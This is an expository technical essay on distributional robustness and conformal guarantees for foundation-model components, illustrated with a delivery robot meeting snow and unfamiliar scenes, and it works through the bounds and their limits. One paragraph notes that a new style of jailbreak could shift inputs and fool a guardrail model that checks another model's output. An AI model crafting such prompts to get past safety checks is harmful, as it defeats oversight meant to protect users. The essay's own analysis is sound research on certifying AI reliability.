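# Distributional robustness guarantees for foundation-model components with open-ended inputs

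## What the guarantee says and why open-ended inputs trouble it

A distributional robustness guarantee is an upper limit on how often software fails. It holds for every input distribution within a stated distance, called the radius, of the one that supplied the test data. The idea comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's vendor plans for the worst distribution with that mean and variance, whereas stochastic programming needs the full distribution of demand and robust optimization plans for the single worst day.

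The same kind of limit would be useful for a foundation-model component, which is a part of a larger system, such as a perception or planning module, that is built on a large pretrained vision or language model. For example, a sidewalk delivery robot might have a component built on a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and produces text. The component receives a camera image and a text question asking whether the path ahead is clear, and outputs "clear" or "not clear". The developers test it on labeled images taken in one city between April and September, and it is wrong on 1% of them.

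That 1% is an illustrative figure, and an optimistic one. *EgoPathBench* (Zhao, Chen and Yang, 2026) tested general-purpose models on indoor scenes with numbered points, asking which points a robot 0.6 m wide could cross. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 75.1%, where guessing gives 50%. The scenes were deliberately hard, and a component tuned for one city's sidewalks should do better.

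### The formula and its distances

Write $P$ for the calibration distribution, the one from which the developers drew their test images, and $h$ for the component. The loss $\ell$ is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the expected loss is simply the failure rate. The guarantee is then

$$\sup_{Q:\;D(Q,P)\,\le\,\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\big]\ \le\ C .$$

The guarantee is that the component's failure rate is at most $C$ under every distribution $Q$ of inputs $X$ and right answers $Y$ whose distance $D$ from $P$ is at most the radius $\rho$. These distributions form the ambiguity set. In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) prove a limit of this form that requires only a bounded loss and no knowledge of the model's internals, which suits a developer who rents the model from someone else.

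The inputs the robot meets in use follow the deployment distribution. The limit $C$ applies if this distribution lies inside the ambiguity set; otherwise the theorem guarantees nothing. At $\rho=0$, the set contains only $P$ and the limit is the 1% itself. A larger radius $\rho$ adds distributions to the set and raises $C$. Once $C$ reaches 100%, the limit is vacuous, meaning it is true but rules nothing out.

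The meaning of a radius such as 0.2 depends on the choice of $D$. Suppose only three kinds of scene exist, arranged on a scale by how different they look.

| Scene | Calibration share | Deployment share | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sidewalk | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Wet sidewalk | 20% | 5% | 1 |
| Snow | 0% | 15% | 3 |

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. Here that event is snow, which has probability 0 in one distribution and 0.15 in the other, so the distance is 0.15. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent definition that is easier to picture, the smallest share of cases one has to change to turn one distribution into the other.

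Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For discrete distributions it is $\sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}}$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of scene $i$ in the two distributions. Here the sum is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.8}+\sqrt{0.2\times0.05}+0=0.9$, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.1}$, about 0.32.

Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, compare it to the work of shoveling a pile of sand into a hole of another shape. Here 15% of the mass moves from wet (1) to snow (3), so the distance is 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. If someone assigns snow the value 10 instead of 3, the Wasserstein distance rises to 1.35, while the other two distances do not change.

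Real photographs have no natural scale like the one in the table. One substitute is the distance between their embeddings, the vectors a pretrained model uses to represent its inputs. But two scenes with nearly the same embedding then count as close, even if only one of them has a hole in the sidewalk.

None of these distances measures harm directly. If the component fails on every snow scene, which make up 15% of deployment inputs, and still fails on 1% of the rest, its failure rate in deployment is 0.85 × 1% + 15%, or about 16%. The 1% error rate measured in calibration can't reveal this, because the calibration images contain no snow.

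### Sampling error and shift

The developers see only $n$ images drawn from $P$. Ten errors in 1,000 images give a 95% confidence interval for the true error rate of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%; a hundred errors in 10,000 narrow it to 0.8% to 1.2%. One purpose of a radius is to cover this gap between the sample and $P$.

Daniel Kuhn and Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani showed in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) that a Wasserstein ball around the sample, if its size is properly calibrated, is a confidence set for the unknown $P$. The ball can shrink as more data arrives. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives another construction whose valid radius also shrinks, going to zero as the calibration sample and the number of simulated scenarios grow.

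The radius can shrink to zero very slowly as the number of images $n$ grows. In the standard result, it falls like $n^{-1/d}$ when the data have $d > 2$ dimensions. At $d=10$, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as many images, and a camera image has far more than ten dimensions. Later methods avoid this slow rate, mostly by replacing the requirement that the ball contain $P$ with a weaker one.

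The radius also has to cover the difference between the calibration and deployment distributions. Ten times as many summer images would make the confidence interval for summer about three times narrower, but the total variation distance to the winter mixture in the table would still be 0.15. Blanchet and colleagues write that choosing the radius for this purpose is "not purely a statistical problem". The choice also depends on how much risk the decision-maker will accept from changes that past data do not show.

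The literature uses one symbol for the radius whether it accounts for sampling error or for shift, so readers can easily mistake a result about sampling error for one about shift. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most existing generalization bounds require the radius to shrink to zero as the amount of data grows. Those bounds protect against overfitting but offer the robot little protection against the shift it faces in December.

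Weber and colleagues account for sampling error and distribution shift separately, partly because Hellinger distance requires it. Under that distance, any continuous distribution lies at the maximum distance of 1 from any finite sample, so a ball around the sample would exclude a continuous $P$ unless it included every distribution. They center the ball on $P$ instead and add separate terms for sampling error, which shrink as $n$ grows. In their formula, $\rho$ covers only the shift, and the user has to supply its value.

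### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that does not use a radius. It outputs a set of answers instead of one, and uses calibration data to make the set contain the right answer at a chosen rate. The coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer.

Suppose the robot's component also estimates how many meters of sidewalk ahead are clear, and the developers want an interval that contains the true distance at least 80% of the time. They need a nonconformity score, a number for how badly a candidate answer fits the model's output. The absolute error in meters will do. Ten calibration images give these scores, sorted:

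0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 2.0

The rule Aolaritei and colleagues set out is to multiply the target rate by one more than the number of scores, round up, and take the score at that position. Here 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, so the developers take the ninth score, 1.2. If the component outputs 6 m, the interval runs from 4.8 m to 7.2 m.

This works because, if nothing distinguishes the new case from the ten old ones, its unknown score is equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks when all the scores are ordered. The interval contains the truth exactly when that score is among the lowest nine, which has probability 9/11, or about 82%. Ten scores are too few for a useful 95% guarantee. Since 0.95 × 11 rounds up to 11, the interval would need an eleventh calibration score, which doesn't exist, so it has to contain every possible distance and the bound is again vacuous.

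The formal version of "nothing distinguishes the new case" is exchangeability. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines it as the condition that every reordering of the cases has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but ten images from July followed by one from December violate it if the seasons differ in any way that affects the scores.

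Even when exchangeability holds, coverage is guaranteed only on average over cases, not for each one. If a tenth of the robot's scenes come at dusk, the intervals could cover 89% of daytime scenes and no dusk scenes and still reach 80% overall. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) includes the result that no method can guarantee the stated rate at every input without degenerate sets. The average also runs over possible calibration samples. With only ten scores, about one sample in seven would leave the true coverage below 70%, and the developers could not tell whether they had drawn such a sample.

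Exchangeability means that calibration and deployment cases come from the same distribution, so ordinary conformal prediction sets the radius for shift in the formula above to zero. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that, for a weighted version of the method, mild violations of exchangeability lead only to mild undercoverage. Aolaritei and colleagues allow a nonzero radius, specified by two numbers that someone must choose: the small distance every input may move, and the share of inputs that may change completely. A smear on the robot's lens is a shift of the first kind, and snowfall is closer to the second.

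### What a foundation model changes

For some components, choosing the distance and radius is routine. Suppose the robot also carries a rangefinder that outputs a single number, and its datasheet gives an error of at most 3 cm between −10 and 40 °C. If no reading in use can differ by more than 3 cm from what the test bench would have shown, then no probability mass moves more than 3 cm, so the Wasserstein distance between the bench and street distributions is at most 3 cm. The engineer can take the radius directly from the datasheet. Glass or heavy rain may make the device fail, but a datasheet can list those conditions and a designer can plan around them.

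The vision-language component has no such sheet. Its developers usually do not know what data the underlying model was trained on. *OODBench* (2026), a test set for such models, defines shift relative to the training distribution, which is sensible, but a customer of a closed model cannot apply that definition. Pretraining may well have included many snowy sidewalks, in which case winter is a smaller change than the calibration set suggests. It may also have included the calibration images or close copies of them, in which case the 1% is too low. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns of a related mistake, in which a model looks robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

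The range of possible inputs is also hard to define. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) lists unusual lighting and viewpoints among the things that degrade vision-language models in use. It also lists prompt wording, which benchmarks rarely vary systematically. Zhao and colleagues kept the view and the numbered points the same but asked about a robot 0.6 m wide instead of asking only which points were walkable. This changed the correct answers, and GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.1%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 74.1% to 77.3%.

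People also use these models on tasks for which nobody has calibrated them, which is much of their appeal. *TRACE* (2026) uses CLIPSeg, a model that marks regions of an image in response to a text prompt, to estimate where a robot can drive. It does so zero-shot, without training examples for the task. Unlike a rangefinder, the delivery robot's component that judges clear paths can also be given a new task by typing a sentence. An operator could ask it "Has the light turned green?", and the 1% figure would not apply to its answer.

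Open-ended input shift means that deployment inputs differ from calibration inputs in ways that cannot be listed in advance. On October 26, 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing on a red light and collided with a city bus. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported several people hurt. The Machine Record's case registry entry, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, says the operator blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. Whatever software that robot ran, each of those things is ordinary, but a test plan would not contain the combination. Snow, by contrast, is a condition any developer can think of. Operators also keep moving into new streets. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service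 to Chicago's South Side* (2026) describes one company's robots starting work in three more neighborhoods.

With language models, the deployment distribution also changes in response to the component. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, finds exchangeability hard to justify in deployed systems because users adapt to earlier responses, tools feed results back and model updates change behavior. Xie therefore favors methods that track a changing stream, but does not give up on conformal prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly describes robustness for foundation models as "closer to monitoring a dynamical system than to certifying a static classifier".

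Designers have other tools that do not depend on a radius. An interface filter sits between the component and the rest of the system and blocks inputs or outputs outside a stated set. The sidewalk robot's navigation system in *WayTrace* (2026) forces every model output into a fixed format with a reason field and a command field. This stops malformed output, but not a well-formed command to turn the wrong way. Abstention means declining to answer and passing the case to a person or a simpler system. The model in *Learning Language-Conditioned Traversability Representations for Adaptive Visual Navigation* (2026) does something similar when it predicts that a route is not feasible, returning a refusal instead of a path. That refusal is based on the route's feasibility, whereas an abstention would be based on the model's own reliability. A runtime monitor raises an alarm when inputs or outputs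 look unreliable during use, and a fallback, such as stopping at the curb, takes over after an alarm or an abstention.

This leaves two questions about the robot and components like it. Can anyone give reasons, before deployment, to believe that the deployment distribution will lie within a given radius? If not, what can the developers still claim about how often the component, or the robot around it, will fail?

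## What the proofs promise as the radius grows

If the delivery robot's developers have a radius they can trust (whether anyone can provide one is a separate problem), they can calculate the failure rate the guarantee still permits. For a component that is wrong on 1% of its calibration images, that rate rises from 5.7% at a Hellinger radius of 0.1 to 14% at 0.2 and 54% at 0.5.

### How the Hellinger bound works

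These figures come from Weber and colleagues' theorem. Its inputs are the radius, the mean and variance of the loss on the calibration distribution $P$, and the largest value the loss can take.

The proof represents each probability distribution by the square root of its density, which is a vector of length 1 because the density sums to 1. If $\psi_P$ and $\psi_Q$ are the vectors for $P$ and some shifted distribution $Q$, their inner product equals $1-H^2$, where $H$ is the Hellinger distance. The inner product measures how nearly the vectors point the same way. It ranges from 1 for identical distributions to 0 for distributions with no overlap, whose vectors are at right angles.

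A third vector, $\ell\psi_P$, is $\psi_P$ multiplied at each input by the loss there. Its inner product with $\psi_P$ is the mean loss on $P$, and its inner product with itself is the mean squared loss, so the developers can estimate both. The only unknown is its inner product with $\psi_Q$. The Gram matrix of the three vectors is the table of all their inner products. Its determinant is the squared volume of the box they span, so it cannot be negative. This condition is a quadratic inequality that confines the unknown inner product to an interval. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then turns the lower end of the interval into a lower limit on the expected loss under $Q$. The same argument applied to accuracy instead of error gives a lower limit on accuracy, which is an upper limit on failure.

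For a loss that is simply right or wrong, the variance is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the calibration error rate, so that one number supplies both inputs. The bound on the error rate $\varepsilon_Q$ under any $Q$ within Hellinger radius $\rho$ is

$$\varepsilon_Q\ \le\ \varepsilon\;+\;2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\;+\;\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2\varepsilon).$$

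At $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1$ the three terms are 1%, 2.8% and just under 2%, which add up to 5.7%.

The formula is simpler when written with angles. Let $\sin\varphi=\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\cos\theta=1-\rho^2$. The right-hand side is then $\sin^2(\varphi+\theta)$. An error rate of 1% corresponds to an angle of 5.7°, and a radius of 0.1 lets the arrow swing another 8.1°, so the bound is $\sin^2(13.8°)\approx0.057$. The angles also explain the theorem's condition that $\rho^2\le 1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. At the largest radius this allows, the two angles add up to 90° and the bound reaches 100%, so the condition excludes only radii at which the bound would be vacuous. For the robot, that limit is $\rho\approx0.949$.

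When the loss allows partial credit, the limit depends on the variance of the loss as well as its mean. For example, two components can both have a mean loss of 0.5, one by losing exactly 0.5 on every input and the other by losing 0 on half of them and 1 on the rest. At $\rho=0.1$ the general version of the theorem gives a limit of 0.51 for the first and 0.64 for the second. Changing the mix of familiar inputs can raise the second component's mean loss considerably, but it cannot raise the first's, which is the same on all of them.

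The 1% error rate is also an estimate. Because the bound rises with $\varepsilon$, the developers can use the upper end of a confidence interval for $\varepsilon$ instead. Ten errors in 1,000 images gave an upper end of about 1.8%, which makes the bound at radius 0.1 about 7.4%. A hundred errors in 10,000 images gave 1.2%, which makes the bound 6.2%. More images would lower the bound toward 5.7%, but not below it.

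### How much novelty a radius allows

A Hellinger distance of 0.1 means little to someone who runs delivery robots. It is easier to judge as a share of new inputs. Suppose a share $h$ of the inputs in use is wholly unlike anything in the calibration distribution, while the rest follow that distribution unchanged. Weber and colleagues derive the distance for such a mixture, which in this notation is

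$$\rho^2 = 1-\sqrt{1-h}\,.$$

The table applies this to the component with 1% error. The last column assumes the component fails on every new input and still fails on 1% of the familiar ones.

| Hellinger radius | Certified error | New inputs that use up the radius | Error if all new inputs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
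| 0.5 | 54% | 44% | 44% |
| 0.949 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

A radius of 0.1 covers cases where about one input in fifty is new. To promise an error rate of at most 2%, double what they measured, the developers have to keep the radius below 0.03. New inputs can then make up only about 0.17% of the total, or roughly one image in 575.

The certified figures exceed those in the last column because a Hellinger ball contains worse shifts than new inputs. The worst distribution at radius 0.1 has no new inputs. It increases the share of scenes on which the component already fails from 1% to 5.7% of the traffic. If those failures happen mostly at dusk, for example, a company that moves its deliveries to the evening could produce something close to this distribution without showing the robot any unfamiliar scenes. Because this distribution is in the ball, nobody can prove a tighter bound from the error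 rate and the Hellinger radius alone. A tighter bound requires an added assumption about the shift or the model.

A wrong answer is a single event, so a total variation radius of 0.02 raises the error rate by at most two percentage points. For a mixture with 2% new inputs, this limits the error rate to 3%, compared with 5.7% using Hellinger distance. But a developer who knows only that the Hellinger distance is 0.1 cannot use the 3% limit, because the total variation distance could be as large as 0.14, which would give a limit of 15%. Which distance is more useful therefore depends on which one the developer has grounds to bound.

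At the winter mixture's Hellinger distance of 0.32, the certified error is 27%, while the actual error is about 16% if the component fails on all snow. The guarantee would have been true and not absurdly loose, but few operators would send a robot over a crossing with an error bound of 27%.

A better model lowers the bound by a smaller factor than it lowers the calibration error. When the calibration error falls tenfold, to 0.1%, the bound falls from 5.7% to 3% at radius 0.1 and from 14% to 9.6% at radius 0.2. With no calibration error, the formula reduces to $\rho^2(2-\rho^2)$, which is the share $h$ of wholly new inputs that the radius allows. No certified error rate can be lower than this share, because the guarantee has to cover the case where the component fails on all of those inputs.

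This assumption may be far too harsh for a foundation model, since a large pretrained network has probably seen snow and may judge snowy sidewalks well. If it got half of the new inputs right, a shift in which they made up 7.8% of all inputs would produce an error rate of about 4.8%, compared with the certified 14%. The bound may therefore be a poor predictor of performance, but the developers can't guarantee a lower error rate without evidence about the new inputs, which the calibration error rate doesn't provide.

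Weber and colleagues tested the theorem on networks that were large for this kind of work, including an EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and BERT on Yelp reviews. Their certificates held with 99% confidence and were non-vacuous, which earlier methods had not achieved at ImageNet scale. To compare observed errors with the bound, they drew 100,000 random class mixtures from CIFAR-10 and Yelp, some with classes the model had never seen. All the observed errors fell inside the certified range, most of them well inside it. Random mixtures seldom come near the worst case, so we would expect a wide gap even if the bound were exact.

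Another of their tests came much closer to the limit. They colored handwritten digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red, trained a classifier to separate the two groups, and then swapped the colors in a growing share of test images. The classifier had learned color instead of shape, so it failed on the swapped images. The certificate tracked the observed error closely because, with almost no calibration error, the bound equals the share of new images, which here were the swapped images the classifier got wrong.

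### Bounds for language models

Retrieval-augmented language models look up relevant documents or examples and add them to the prompt before answering. In *C-RAG*, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) extended the Hellinger bound to these models and combined it with the sampling-error calculations used in conformal methods. They tested it mainly with Llama-2-7b on four datasets. One involves writing email subject lines, another writing sentences that use a given list of concepts, and the other two describing structured data in prose. The loss was 1 minus ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a reference text's word sequence the output reproduces.

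With 15 retrieved examples per prompt, the limits rose roughly in a straight line with the radius and stayed non-trivial up to 0.2. In terms of novelty that is about 8% wholly new inputs. The starting point was already high on some tasks. For email subject lines, Llama-2-7b with five retrieved examples had a certified loss of 0.836 before any shift, and the loss cannot exceed 1. (ROUGE-L punishes a good subject line worded differently from the reference, so 0.836 does not mean that 84% of the outputs were bad.)

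The shifts in these tests were artificial. Kang and colleagues drew existing test examples, gave them random weights, and computed the Hellinger distance from the weights. Every "shifted" test set therefore contained the same kinds of emails and records in different proportions. The weights were also unrelated to how badly the model did on each example, so one would expect the average loss to move very little. The observed losses stayed below the certified ones, as the theorem requires. The experiment provides no evidence about emails from another company, or requests of a kind the dataset lacks.

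Later work on newer models has mostly avoided general radii. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a safety system for models such as Llama-3.1. The model writes one claim at a time, a second "guardrail" model checks each claim, and the system goes back and rewrites any claim the guardrail flags. The paper's two main theorems bound the risk of unsafe output only when the inputs don't shift, that is, at a radius of zero. The risk they bound is also the guardrail's own estimate. A new style of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) could both shift the inputs and fool the guardrail.

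*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) allows a restricted kind of shift. Its method assumes that no input is more than a fixed number of times as likely in deployment as in calibration. This rules out wholly new inputs, because an input with zero probability in calibration must also have zero probability in deployment. The method refuses unless it can jointly certify that the system answers at least a set share of questions and that at most a set share of its answers are wrong.

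The experiments covered 1,024 settings. When the method was given the exact ratio by which each input's likelihood had changed, it issued 583 certificates. When it had to estimate those ratios, it issued 8. None of these certificates proved wrong. A standard distributionally robust method, included for comparison, issued none. The method being tested issued no certificate when a real question-answering workload moved from SQuAD, which draws on Wikipedia, to NewsQA, which draws on news articles. It avoided overclaiming, but the result is discouraging because going from encyclopedia text to news is a small step compared with what people ask of language models in practice.

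A certificate that makes no allowance for such a move can fail when one occurs. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) calibrated abstention thresholds for six open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. When Kotte applied the thresholds to other datasets, the systems exceeded their error target in 14 of 16 cases. These were hard cases because the models' average error on the new data was above the target before any abstention.

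Kotte also proves how much abstention such cases require. If the error rate in deployment is $\mu$ and the target is $\alpha$, any method must decline at least a fraction $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of inputs, even if it knows exactly which answers are wrong. For the robot, with a 16% error rate in winter and a 5% target, this minimum is about 11%. So a component that passed one scene in nine to a remote operator could in principle meet the target in winter, if it picked the right scenes.

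### From shifted inputs to shifted scores

The bounds so far limit an error rate. Conformal prediction instead fixes the error rate in advance and lets the set of answers grow with the radius, which makes the radius's effect easier to see. The Lévy–Prokhorov method of Aolaritei and colleagues uses two parameters, the distance $\delta$ that every input may move and the share $h$ of inputs that may change completely. When $\delta=0$, the ambiguity set is a total variation ball of radius $h$.

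Camera images have too many dimensions for anyone to work with such a set directly, but conformal prediction uses only their nonconformity scores, and each score is a single number. Suppose the score changes by at most $k$ times the distance an input moves, so that $k$ is a Lipschitz constant of the scoring function. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that a shift of size $(\delta,h)$ in the images then becomes at worst a shift of size $(k\delta,h)$ in the scores. This is because inputs that moved by $\delta$ have scores that moved by at most $k\delta$, and the share $h$ stays the same.

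The worst case is easy to find when scores lie on a line. An adversary raises every score by $k\delta$, then makes the scores of a share $h$ of the cases as high as possible. To keep coverage at $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate, the developers have to choose a threshold that covers a share $1-\alpha+h$ of the calibration scores, then add $k\delta$ to it.

The component that estimates clear sidewalk had ten calibration errors, the largest being 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0 m. For 80% coverage, the developers used the ninth smallest, 1.2 m. If every error can rise by up to 0.1 m and 10% of scenes can change completely, they need a rank of at least $0.9\times11=9.9$ to keep 80% coverage, so they take the tenth error and add 0.1 m to get 2.1 m. An output of 6 m then means "between 3.9 and 8.1 m" instead of "between 4.8 and 7.2 m". The new range is wider, but a planner could still use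 it.

If the movable share rises to 15%, the rank becomes 11, as it did for a 95% target without any shift, and the interval has to contain every distance. A larger calibration set can prevent this only while $h$ is below $\alpha$. When $h$ reaches $\alpha$, the adversary can give 20% of the cases arbitrarily high scores. A set that leaves out any answer because its score is high may then miss all of those cases and use up the entire allowance for error, so in the limit only the set of all answers is safe.

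A component that answers "clear" or "not clear" would then output both answers for every image. The less error the developers tolerate, the fewer new scenes it takes to cause this. They can allow for nearly 20% wholly new scenes if they tolerate 20% error, but if they tolerate only 1%, one new scene in a hundred is enough to make the set useless. A different proof gives the Hellinger bound the same floor when the calibration error is zero.

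Unlike a pure total variation ball, the method does not force the developers to count snow as a complete change. If they can argue that a snowy image lies within distance $\delta$ of some calibration image, it adds $k\delta$ to the width instead of using up part of the error allowance. In their tests on MNIST and ImageNet, Aolaritei and colleagues added noise to the pixels and replaced up to 5% of the labels, half of the 10% error they tolerated, and coverage held. However, they did not use a proved value of $k$. They found the global Lipschitz constant "rather loose" and set $k=2$, which worked on the data they tried. For wildlife-camera photographs, where the shift was not artificial, they tried a range of values for both parameters.

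A proved constant is even harder to get for large models. Standard self-attention, the central operation in a transformer, has no finite global Lipschitz constant. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the attention formula and capped the weights during training so that a finite bound existed. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, their 145-million-parameter language model, tiny by current standards, predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of that size. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required a bound of $10^{264}$, and a guarantee that multiplies a distance by such a number is vacuous at any distance of practical interest. The true sensitivity is surely far lower, since the largest activation they saw in that last model, over a batch of 393,000 tokens, was only 160. They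 also trained a much smaller model on Shakespeare with a bound below 2 and 60% accuracy, so tight constants are possible for narrow tasks. For general text, nobody in this line of work had both a tight constant and competitive accuracy.

### The effect of dimension

The Hellinger bound requires no Lipschitz constant, but it has its own problem with high-dimensional inputs, where many tiny changes add up to a large distance.

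Take an embedding with 384 coordinates, a common length for small pretrained encoders. Suppose the coordinates are independent and each follows a normal distribution. In deployment, every coordinate's mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations, perhaps because a new camera has slightly warmer colors. For normal distributions with the same spread,

$$H^2 = 1-e^{-\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/8},$$

where $\Delta$ lists the moves in standard deviations. Here $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2=384\times0.01=3.84$, so $H\approx0.62$, and the certified error for the component with 1% calibration error is 71%. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths.

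| Coordinates, each shifted by 0.1 standard deviations | Hellinger distance | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.34 | 31% |
| 384 | 0.62 | 71% |
| 768 | 0.79 | 92% |
| 1,843 or more | 0.95 or more | 100% |

The two distributions look almost the same in any single coordinate but are easy to tell apart when all 384 are combined. A program that just adds up the coordinates could correctly label an image as "old camera" or "new camera" about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hellinger distance measures how easy the distributions are to tell apart. It doesn't measure whether the warmer colors make the component any worse at finding a clear path, and quite possibly they don't.

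Real embedding coordinates are correlated, which can raise or lower both the Hellinger distance and the certified error. Suppose every pair of the 384 coordinates has a correlation of 0.5. If all the means move the same way, the shift follows a direction in which images already vary a lot, such as overall brightness. The distance drops to 0.05 and the certified error to 2.9%. If half of the means move up and the other half down, the shift follows a direction in which calibration images hardly vary. The distance then rises to 0.79 and the certified error to 92%, even though each coordinate moves by the same small amount as before. Someone who wants to defend a small radius therefore has to know the direction of the shift as well as its size.

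Even without distribution shift, the sampling radius of a Wasserstein ball falls only like $n^{-1/d}$. At $d=384$, halving it takes $2^{384}$ times as many images, a number with 116 digits. *Comparing structured ambiguity sets for stochastic optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) shows that if the input splits into independent blocks, the rate depends on the dimension of the largest block instead of the full dimension. With blocks of five coordinates, halving the radius takes 32 times as many samples. The paper's example concerns several drones trying to reach a target, where it makes sense to treat the drones as independent. The coordinates of an image embedding, however, all describe the same scene, so they are unlikely to be independent.

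Li and colleagues avoid the slow rate by bounding the loss in the deployment environment directly. Under their assumptions, the statistical error falls like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. If the deployment distribution lies outside the ball, the bound grows by the Lipschitz constant of the loss times the distance to the ball, which makes it more useful than a theorem that applies only inside the ball. But this extra term depends on the Lipschitz constant again, and more calibration data doesn't reduce the distance. They also give an example showing that ordinary, non-robust training can't avoid a penalty proportional to the shift.

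Working with scores instead of inputs removes most of the dimensional problem. By the data-processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same procedure cannot make them easier to tell apart. If the new camera's 384 small changes move a one-dimensional score by only 0.1 standard deviations, the first row of the table applies, with a certified error of 2.2%, instead of the third, with 71%. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies this to language models that either return an answer or decline. After a shift, the expected rate of wrong answers returned is at most the calibrated target plus a gap, which measures only changes in how often a wrong answer passes the acceptance threshold. If the model and the checker stay the same, the gap is at most the total variation distance between the old and new problems, and it may be far smaller.

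It is hard to find out how small the radius is. A nonconformity score compares the model's output with the right answer, so measuring how the scores have shifted requires labeled cases from deployment. Simplifying the score further does not help. The simplest score records only whether the component was right or wrong, and the distance between two distributions of that score depends only on the two error rates. To find that radius, the developers would have to know how often the robot fails in December, which is what they wanted to learn from the guarantee.

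## Proofs that calibration data cannot supply the radius

When testing ends in September, the robot's developers have 1,000 labeled images, none of them from the winter. They can compute the error rate from these images, but a short proof shows that no rule can compute the radius from them with 95% confidence unless it almost always returns a radius so large that the bound is vacuous.

### Two worlds with the same calibration data

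In a snow-free world, the robot encounters the same mix of scenes all year, and the deployment distribution equals $P$. In a snowy world, winter brings the mixture with 15% snow, at a total variation distance of 0.15 from $P$. In both worlds, the developers draw their images from $P$ between April and September, so any particular set of 1,000 images is equally probable in both.

Suppose a rule returns a radius of 0.05 for 90% of possible calibration sets. It does so in both worlds, so its radius is too small at least 90% of the time in the snowy one. A rule that is right 95% of the time in the snowy world has to return 0.15 or more for 95% of calibration sets. It then does the same in the snow-free world, where a radius of zero would be enough.

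Nothing limits winter to 15% snow. Write $S$ for the calibration set of $n$ images and $\hat\rho(S)$ for the radius the rule returns. A claim of 95% confidence requires

$$\Pr_{S\sim P^n}\big[\hat\rho(S)\ \ge\ D(Q,P)\big]\ \ge\ 0.95\quad\text{for every deployment distribution } Q.$$

The calibration set does not depend on $Q$, so $Q$ matters only through $D(Q,P)$. If $Q$ has no overlap with $P$, the total variation and Hellinger distances are both 1, so the rule has to return a radius of 1 for at least 95% of calibration sets, and a ball of that radius contains every distribution. Under Wasserstein distance, if nothing limits how far inputs can move, no finite radius is large enough. The argument holds for any $n$.

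A Bayesian analysis has the same problem. The images can change the developers' beliefs about $P$, but not their beliefs about how far December's distribution will be from $P$, unless their prior already links that distance to $P$.

The developers might skip the radius and try to estimate the December failure rate directly. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a limit on this using two worlds that differ in the model instead of the weather. Suppose snow makes up a share $e$ of calibration scenes and $s$ of deployment scenes. One model copes with snow, the other fails on it, and they behave identically otherwise. In at least one of these worlds, any estimate of the deployment failure rate made from $n$ calibration images has an expected error of at least

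$$\frac{sL}{4}\,(1-e)^n ,$$

where $L$ is the gap between the bad model's failure rates on snow and on other scenes. With 15% snow in deployment, one snow scene per 10,000 in calibration, 1,000 images and $L=0.99$, this comes to 3.4 percentage points. The constant is loose. If calibration contains no snow at all, the possible failure rates are 1% and about 16%, and the best the developers can do is guess halfway and be off by 7.4 points either way.

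If one scene in 10,000 has snow, developers would need about 30,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This theorem covers only passive sampling, and developers who think of snow can photograph it instead. But they can't look for a combination like the one behind the Tallinn collision if they have never thought of it.

### Adapting to a new distribution

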